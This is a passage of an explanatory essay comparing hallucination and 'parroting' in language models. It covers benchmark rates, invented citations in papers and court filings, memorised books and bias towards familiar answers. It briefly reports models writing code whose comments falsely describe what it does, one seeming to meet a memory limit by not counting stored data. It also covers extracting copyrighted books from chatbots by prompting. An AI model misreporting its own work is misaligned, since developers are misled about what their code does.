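To look for the board inside the model, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate program that reads a network's internal activity, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer it was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe of an untrained network. Because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, they also altered the activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then checked whether the model predicted the moves that would be legal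 on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe to read the board well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler, linear representation of the board in the same model, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examined the question in several other language models.

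These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that learning to predict sequences can only produce a list of which tokens tend to follow which. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because a list of Othello moves determines the position of the whole board, while a newspaper article leaves out almost everything about the town it describes. Salvaggio allows that a language model may have a model of its own closed world, and Othello-GPT fits that description. Othello-GPT also has no bearing on communicative intent, since the 20 million games were random and not meant to communicate anything.

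Bender and Koller's general objection is that internal representations lack an interpretation, meaning some way to test them for truth against a world. Othello-GPT's internal board seems to have one, because anyone can compare it with the real board. A defender of the parrot view could answer that Li and colleagues provided the interpretation when they trained the probe on real board positions. But altering discs on the internal board changed the model's own predictions, which is hard to explain if the board existed only in the researchers' interpretation.

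### Models that learn from more than text

Bender and Koller describe two tests that they call ridiculous. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but never sees what any program does when it runs. It then has to execute a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They argue that both tasks are impossible because the training data doesn't link form, such as code or text, to what it is about.

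Many current models train on links between language and something outside it, which Bender and Koller call grounding. The models learn from images paired with text, and developers reward them for code that passes tests when a computer runs it. Bender and Koller anticipated both cases. They write that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend. When colleagues objected that the code on GitHub already includes tests listing inputs and expected outputs, Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial grounding.

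So the claim about training no longer holds for these models, and the argument from form alone can't show that they lack meaning. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) similarly argues that "stochastic parrot" described models fresh from next-token pretraining, which are nothing like today's chatbots. This doesn't prove that the chatbots understand anything, because an image of a coconut links the word to an object but doesn't show what A wanted to say about it.

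In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues say that steering a model towards certain styles or topics does not give it communicative intent, and that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Salvaggio's short version of the phrase also stresses fluent text without accountability. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls this version of the argument "caged" because no engineering result, including better training data, can refute it. But a court could make a company accountable for its chatbot's statements without any change to the model's weights, so accountability is an odd test of what a model understands, even though it is a good thing to demand of companies.

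Salvaggio is less sure about the claim that a language model produces text without any representation of the reader's state of mind. Post-training uses people's ratings of replies, so an industry now adjusts models to suit an imagined reader.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey in which about half of the language technology researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

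### Where the two faults overlap

We don't need to settle that dispute to recognise parroting as a failure. Hallucination depends on whether a statement is true or supported, while parroting depends on where the answer came from and whether it fits the task. For simple questions about the world, with no document supplied, the two combine like this:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied** | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?", the model answers "Paris". *Parroting only* | The model says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. *Parroting and hallucination* |
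| **New** | The model correctly adds two long numbers that never appeared together in its training text. *Neither* | The model makes up a birthday for an obscure librarian. *Hallucination only* |

Copying is often what the user wants. Someone who asks for Curie's birthday should get the copied date, which is true. The Great Wall answer is both hallucination and parroting because the user wanted a fact and the model repeated a popular misconception. The same sentence would have been a good answer if the user had asked for a list of common misconceptions.

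An answer should also count as "copied" only if that particular answer came from somewhere else. The Great Wall answer did, but the model had no birthday to copy for the librarian. The date it made up does follow a familiar pattern, since thousands of biographies give a date after "born on". But if that counted as copying, almost everything a model writes would too, and every hallucination would be parroting by definition.

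The table leaves out parroting that makes no factual claim. "Cool idea, great job!" was a poor answer to a request for improvements to a catapult, but it contained no factual error.

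## Where do models hallucinate today, and how often?

A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on what researchers ask it. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, got only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects. On HalluHard, a newer test of deliberately difficult questions, GPT-5 with reasoning had a hallucination rate of 65%. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures. The rate also depends on the denominator, which differs between tests.

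### Short factual questions

*AA-Omniscience* measures how many facts a model can recall and how often it guesses when it can't. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) created it for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, using 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models score lower on the new version, so we can't compare its results with older ones.

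Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

This formula excludes correct answers. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and the questions it failed may be a small share of the total.

Suppose two models each get 100 questions and never give partial answers. Model A answers 60 correctly and answers half of the other 40 wrongly. Model B answers 40 correctly and answers 30% of the other 60 wrongly.

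| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 20 | 18 |
| No answer | 20 | 42 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 31% |

A is much worse than B by the firm's measure, but they are nearly equal when false answers are counted as a share of all questions. An answer from A also deserves more trust, because a quarter of A's answers are false, compared with almost a third of B's. The firm's rate is a good measure of how readily a model guesses, but not of how likely a given answer is to be wrong.

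The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the benchmark's leaderboard from around the start of November contain enough figures to calculate how many false answers some leading models gave. In this table, "about" marks numbers calculated this way.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
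|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 70% | about 22 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard. Compared with Carbon, it got ten more questions per hundred right, but also about 17 more wrong. A user who checks every answer could benefit from that trade, but one who checks none could be much worse off.

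OpenAI's newest models guess more readily than their predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, while GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more false answers, because it covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 66% while its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 59%, it still gives about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions.

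News reports sometimes give different figures for the same benchmark. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, calls Carbon's rate the lowest among models that get at least 45% of questions right, but the firm's own page lists Carbon at 11%. The 4.2% figure and the description both fit Gemini 4 Argon, so Voss may have confused the two models.

### Long answers with sources

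People also ask for explanations that contain dozens of claims, and then ask about the details. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test models in conversations like these. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each about legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 about programming. One legal question is whether a court would admit testimony that a man accused of assault had said he was leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. The model being tested has to cite a source for its factual claims, except on the programming questions.

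An automated judge then picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support what the model wrote. In one failure, a model cited a real paper about a test called SimpleQA and wrote that the test's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

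In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the percentage of checked claims that fail. In programming, it is the percentage of replies that contain at least one made-up package, function or installation command. The average therefore mixes two kinds of rate.

| Rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
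|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but its rate in programming rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's rate in law. Search was better at preventing invented sources than invented content. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, while the share with content that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, which made it hard to check the details of papers.

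These rates don't measure how many claims were false, because the judge's instructions are strict. A claim with several parts fails if the source leaves any one of them unsupported, and a legal citation with the wrong year fails even if the case is real. A true statement with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination. That rule makes sense for a lawyer who needs to cite the source, but it makes the models look less accurate than they would in a test of facts alone.

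The judge is itself a language model. When Fan and colleagues compared it with two human annotators on about 120 claims, it agreed with them on references 97% of the time and on content 88% of the time. The humans agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. A gap of two or three points between models therefore shouldn't carry much weight, but the effect of web search is far too large to dismiss as judge error.

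In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the text they are continuing. GPT-5.2 without reasoning provides some direct evidence for this. On the research questions, it later repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first replies. But Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256, so copied references can't explain much of its later error rate. The follow-up questions may simply be harder, because the second model is instructed to make them specific.

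In programming conversations, the hallucination rate fell in later turns. These conversations tend to start with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer chances to make things up.

The models hallucinate more often about obscure subjects. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 29% of its replies about Python but in 62% of those about Elixir, a much less common programming language. Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, some real and some made up. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was made up, and more often gave a wrong answer when it was real but obscure. The training text may contain just enough about an artwork from a small gallery to give a guess some chance of being right.

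Randomness in choosing tokens had almost no effect on hallucination. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate only from 60.0% to 59.6%. Newer and larger models hallucinated less. Without reasoning or search, the average rate fell from 85.1% for the smallest GPT-5 model to 71.8% for the standard one and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. All the models the study tested are from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, so these figures may be too high for the best models of late 2026.

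### Code for things that don't exist

Models were fairly good at declining questions about made-up artworks, but they often write code that uses made-up software. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible programming requests. Some name a package that doesn't exist. Others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as keeping an exact count of the different items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. A model should point out the problem, or correct the package name if it is only misspelled.

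Dasu and colleagues gave these requests to 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, along with 91 similar requests that did have a solution, to catch any model that refused everything. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses.

The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer, for example by using the correctly spelled package. The best model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 23% and the worst, CodeLlama 7B, on 90%.

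One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models failed. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, replied with an installation command, sample code, a list of options and a security tip. The mistake can be dangerous because of slopsquatting, in which an attacker publishes malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, and developers who follow a model's instructions install it.

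Larger models were much better at recognising impossible mathematics than nonexistent packages. On theoretical impossibilities, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion weights to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. On plausible but nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. For packages from npm (JavaScript) and crates.io (Rust), the two most troublesome collections, even the large models hallucinated 85% of the time.

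These figures come from trick requests, so ordinary users should see far fewer failures. On the 91 solvable requests, the same models hallucinated in 5% of their 1,547 responses and wrongly refused only once. The study also left out the leading closed models, such as GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so we can't tell from it how they would do.

All 17 models failed on 11 of the impossible requests, and none failed on 10 others. Differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, more than twice the 15% from differences between models. Models hallucinated 14% of the time when a request misspelled a package name, and 94% of the time when it named a correctly spelled but fictional npm package.

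The wording around the request also seemed to matter. Dasu and colleagues placed each one in one of ten frames, such as a deadline or a request from a manager:

| Frame | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| An example for internal documentation | 64% |
| Modernising a service | 63% |
| A request from a tech lead | 56% |
| A deadline | 52% |
| A quick question | 44% |
| Someone learning the language | 43% |

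The gap of about 21 points between documentation and the two question frames has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points. Each request appeared in only one frame, so the comparison is between different groups of 20 to 30 requests, and some groups may have been harder than others. However, the frames stayed in the same order after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request. Even if the whole gap comes from the wording, asking as a learner produced a hallucination more than four times in ten.

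Models also misdescribe their own code. In 43% of the hallucinations, the code could run, but a comment, function name or explanation was false about what the code did. One request that all 17 models failed was for the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", a fictional method for indexing text in a fixed amount of memory. The model gpt-oss 120B described the method in the style of a research paper and credited both real and invented authors. Its code appeared to meet the memory limit only because it left the stored data out of the count, which a developer would have missed by checking only that the program ran.

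### Invented references in published papers

Researchers can measure how many hallucinations reach finished documents by checking scientific references, since a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. Tests with difficult questions can't measure this, because people may notice and delete hallucinations before a document is finished. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central.

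Zhao and colleagues searched for each reference's title in large databases of academic work, cleaned up the titles they could not find and tried again, and finally looked in Google Scholar. Some real references still had no match, for instance because of formatting errors. The share without a match was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose sharply. They treat the earlier level as ordinary error and count only the excess as hallucinated, so they can estimate how many references are invented but cannot say for certain which ones.

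By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were invented, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. Papers on arXiv have about 30 references each, so that rate works out to roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. The invented references were spread thinly across many papers, usually among real ones.

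Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their data stop in August, so this figure assumes that the trend continued for the rest of the year. It is probably an underestimate, because the method only detects titles that don't exist and misses real papers that don't support the claim they are cited for, which were the more common problem in HalluHard.

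In earlier experiments, between 20% and 91% of the references that models suggested were invented. The rates in published papers are far lower, partly because those papers also include references that authors found themselves, and presumably also because authors remove some of the invented ones. Moderators and reviewers do not remove many. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of their hallucinated references remained.

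According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a separate study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fabricated references, with 4,046 among the roughly 97 million it checked in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about one in 370. Part of the difference must come from the dates, since the Lancet rate covers several years and Zhao's is for one month near the peak. The Lancet study also checked only references with a standard identifier (a DOI or PubMed number), which invented references may well lack. Both studies found a clear increase, but the true number remains very uncertain.

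Papers by specialists in language technology also contain apparently invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in 0.28% of papers from the field's main conferences in 2024 (20 papers) and 2.59% in 2025 (275 papers).

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have submitted invented references too. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. We can't turn this count into a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many fabricated citations went unnoticed. The increase could come from wider use of AI, closer checking by judges and opposing lawyers, or both. In one case, a court sanctioned lawyers more than $110,000 for citing 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

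## Where do models repeat familiar patterns instead of answering?

Parroting is harder to count than hallucination because it depends on where an answer came from. A judge can tell that a cited case doesn't exist without knowing how the model came up with it. To identify parroting, researchers need either a text to compare with the model's output or a task whose right answer differs from the familiar one.

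### Passages stored word for word

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books 14 models could reproduce exactly. The books came from Books3, a notorious collection of nearly 200,000 titles that developers had used to train several of the models. Cooper and colleagues worked through each book in small steps:

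1. They took a passage of 100 tokens and gave the model the first 50.
2. They calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the 50 tokens' probabilities, each given all the text before it.
3. They moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation, until they reached the end of the book.

A continuation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so even 50 tokens at 90% each would have a combined probability of only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token, far higher than in ordinary prose.

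They checked this threshold on books published in 2025, after the training data for Meta's Llama models ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to it. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. In one book it could continue only a few passages, including lines from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech, which appear all over the web.

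This table shows how much of two novels lies in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability:

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
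| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given just the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. But it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, so an average across books would obscure the few famous ones it can reproduce.

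These models simply continue text, but some commercial chatbots could do the same thing. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got 76.8% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 just by asking them to continue it.

In these experiments, the researchers wanted the model to reproduce existing text. It would be parroting if someone asked for a new story about a boy wizard and got J. K. Rowling's sentences. The experiments show that such passages are stored in the model's weights, but not how often the model reproduces them when nobody wants a copy.

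### The familiar version of a story

In a 1995 episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, Jerry takes a lie detector test because he won't admit to watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. A blogger remembered this correctly and asked Claude Opus 4.8 about it in a hasty message full of typos. The model replied that George took the test, made up a police officer girlfriend for him called Gwen, and attributed George's best line to Jerry.

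In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg then ran about 2,250 tests on this and similar questions, after publishing predictions of the results. The table shows how often four of Anthropic's models got the lie detector question wrong. In the last three columns, the user's message was right, so an error means the model wrongly corrected it.

| Model | Direct question | Original message | Original message with the chatbot's system prompt | Typos removed, with the system prompt |
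|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |

Opus 4.8 could produce the right name, and did so 179 times when asked directly. A tester who used only tidy questions would have found almost no errors, but someone typing on a phone would have got the false version more than half the time. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, was wrong every time it was asked directly, but it never contradicted the original message.

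Opus 5 made the mistake much less often, but when it did, it usually produced the same false story. George took the test in every version, but the girlfriend was Tara in one and Sheila in another. The swap looks like parroting, and the girlfriend's names like ordinary hallucination.

Shubhamg suggests that models give the George version because people have retold it more often, or because it suits George's character. If many web pages say that George took the test, the models are repeating a common misconception, but if none do, they are applying a stereotype to a scene they don't recall well. Only a search of the training text could show which explanation is right. The problem was narrow, since the models got most of the other facts about fiction right, including famous deaths.

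*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a related bias in multiple-choice questions, among small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

### Puzzles with changed terms

A model may repeat the stock answer to a well-known puzzle even when a change in wording has changed the answer. In one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, and the puzzle is famous because so many people say 10. If the question instead says that the bat costs $1, the ball costs 10 cents, and a model that still answers 5 is repeating the answer to the original puzzle.

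Researchers have made many changes of this kind to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *PAPER2LLM++* (2026) quotes a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues (a different Li from the Othello study) that models which solved the original problems often failed on slightly altered ones, with an accuracy gap of up to 20%. The alterations included adding an operation, reversing one, and inserting irrelevant information.

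That result is old and may not hold for current models. *PAPER2LLM++* describes a method for training models on weaknesses reported in research papers. Its first step is to check whether the current model still has the weakness, and training goes ahead only if it does.

When a familiar problem is altered, a model's wrong answers are better evidence of parroting than a drop in accuracy. If they match the answer to the original problem, the model has probably repeated it. Accuracy could drop simply because an extra operation makes the problem longer and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

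A model might also learn a sentence pattern from training without learning the particular answer. MIT EECS's *large language models* news page describes 2025 research that found models can learn to link certain sentence patterns to particular topics, and may then repeat those patterns instead of reasoning.

Researchers can also test for memorisation by comparing a model's results on old and new puzzles, since it can't have memorised puzzles written after its training data ended. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) does this with human-written puzzles whose answers an online community has verified. Six of nine models did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they had memorised the older puzzles, though the newer group had only 36 puzzles.

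Some models did worse on puzzles from after that period. There were only 56 of these, so each score has a standard error of about seven points, and the newest puzzles may also have been harder. Three of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, had a stated training cutoff of June 2026, so these puzzles could have been in their training data anyway. The comparison therefore does not show how much memorisation helps.

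### When the right answer is unlikely text

In some tasks, the right answer can be any string. The rot-13 cipher, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "milk" becomes "zvyx" and "silk" becomes "fvyx". Suppose a coded message says that someone takes coffee with "fvyx". The word decodes to "silk", but "milk" is far more probable after "coffee with", so a model that relies too heavily on probability will write "milk".

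*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) looked for such errors by testing two predictions about models trained to predict the next token. These models should do better when the right output is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant, and they should do better on common tasks than on rare ones. Experiments on the models of the time supported both predictions. The paper adds that, given how these models are trained, it is remarkable that they can decode rot-13 at all.

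A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). On shift ciphers, the family that includes rot-13, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. They found the same pattern when the model decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped certain words with their neighbours.

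The rarity of a task mattered less for o1-preview than for older models. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to form an acronym from the first letter of each word, a task that is common on the web, it scored 100%. When they asked for the second letters instead, it scored 99.9% but used far more tokens. When they made a sorting task harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1-preview did clearly better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

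Unlikely answers can still be harder for a model even when its accuracy is close to perfect. This matters for newer models, which would probably get most of these tasks right. Developers can avoid the problem by having a model write and run a short program, because a program that shifts letters works the same way whether or not the message makes sense.

Models from 2026 still favour familiar answers to some extent, but so do people. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol on Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit several clues. Puzzles with familiar answers, as measured by word frequency and page views, were easier for both models and humans. Wrong answers from the better models and the best human usually still fitted one or two of the clues.

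Favoring probable text is often useful. If a smudge hid the first letter of the coded word, "milk" would be the best guess. It becomes a fault when the input determines the answer and the model gives a more probable one instead.

### The same answer from many models

Many models choose the same word when asked to pick one. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave the prompt "Pick a word" four times to each of 44 models from more than a dozen developers. "Serendipity" made up 41% of all answers, and 27 of the models gave it at least once. The prompt has no wrong answer, so a familiar word isn't a failure, but the results show how strong the models' defaults are.

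Narrower requests gave even more uniform results. Oak made up 94% of the trees, hammer 94% of the tools and rose 91% of the flowers. The default word depended on the language. It was the word for "sun" in Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian, "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish.

Within the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok families, later releases gave the common answers more often, although the latest flagship models partly reversed the trend. Parikh used only one wording for each request and turned off reasoning where possible. The study also didn't compare the models with people, many of whom would probably say "hammer" too.

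Similar answers are a bigger problem when users want ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar the responses were by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that are close for texts with similar meanings. A score near 1 means two texts are very alike.

In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

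In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the responses formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and disagreed that the responses formed two clusters. They found one dominant metaphor and many less common ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, followed by a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). These shares add up to more than 100% because some responses listed several metaphors.

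Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of randomly paired responses, about 0.1 to 0.2, while noting that this wasn't a matched baseline. But "time is a river" and "time is a pickpocket" share a topic and a sentence form, so we would expect them to score much higher than random pairs even though they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

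The count of river metaphors is more convincing than the similarity scores because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But time is an unusually favourable example, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so we don't know how many humans would have chosen a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. This makes sense if the other metaphors already have some probability under the ordinary prompt.

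### Easy questions, asked more than once

If a model sometimes gives a stock answer and sometimes the right one, a single try can miss the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test published in November, addresses this. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photo have no steam rising from them.

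The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change things like the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The main score rewards a model for being consistently right across repeated runs and variations.

The top five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their consistency scores were lower, at 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

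Small error rates would account for much of the drop. If its mistakes are random, a model that is right 98% of the time will get four answers in a row right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). At 96%, the figure is 85%. On a single try, the leading models miss only two to four questions in a hundred. Rojas describes the best score as a failure on one easy question in thirteen, but that score is for whole families of questions.

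Even that rate is probably higher than the rate on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wrote new questions, so models couldn't have memorised the answers.

The exam is only partly a test of parroting. Thirteen of the families require a model to suppress its natural output to follow an instruction, and eight require it to manipulate symbols by rule, regardless of their meaning. But 73% of all wrong answers came from visual perception, and errors such as miscounting mugs usually have little to do with familiar phrases. Extra reasoning also helped much more on text and symbols than on pictures, which suggests that current models can correct many of their first, familiar answers when they reason for longer.

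### New mathematics

Kelly and colleagues introduce their exam by contrasting these failures with AI's achievements in mathematics, including work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

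The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim about parroting, that models only recombine what they have read. Nobody had published a proof in 167 years, so there was none to copy. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before, so we can tell whether it is valid or only sounds valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

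A second, much shorter result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These maps move each point in space to a new one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

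A reader can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. His second point matters because a program that tried enough polynomials at random could in principle find a counterexample without any insight.

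The proof does combine known definitions and theorems, as a defender of the strong claim could point out, but so does nearly every proof by a human. If "recombining" includes a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859, then we can't use the word to identify anything models can't do.

Another reply is that the models had help. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Many systems also check their own attempts. Nature reported that in an earlier test of ten maths problems, the best system solved six by having ChatGPT's answers vetted or improved. Guidance and checking help a model discard bad attempts, but something else has to produce the correct proof, because a checker can only reject wrong ones.

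The strong claim therefore fails, but a model is still more likely to go wrong when the right answer is less familiar than a wrong one, and its mistakes then lean towards the familiar answer. Mathematical discoveries don't refute this weaker claim, because a model that can prove a new theorem can still get facts about a sitcom wrong.

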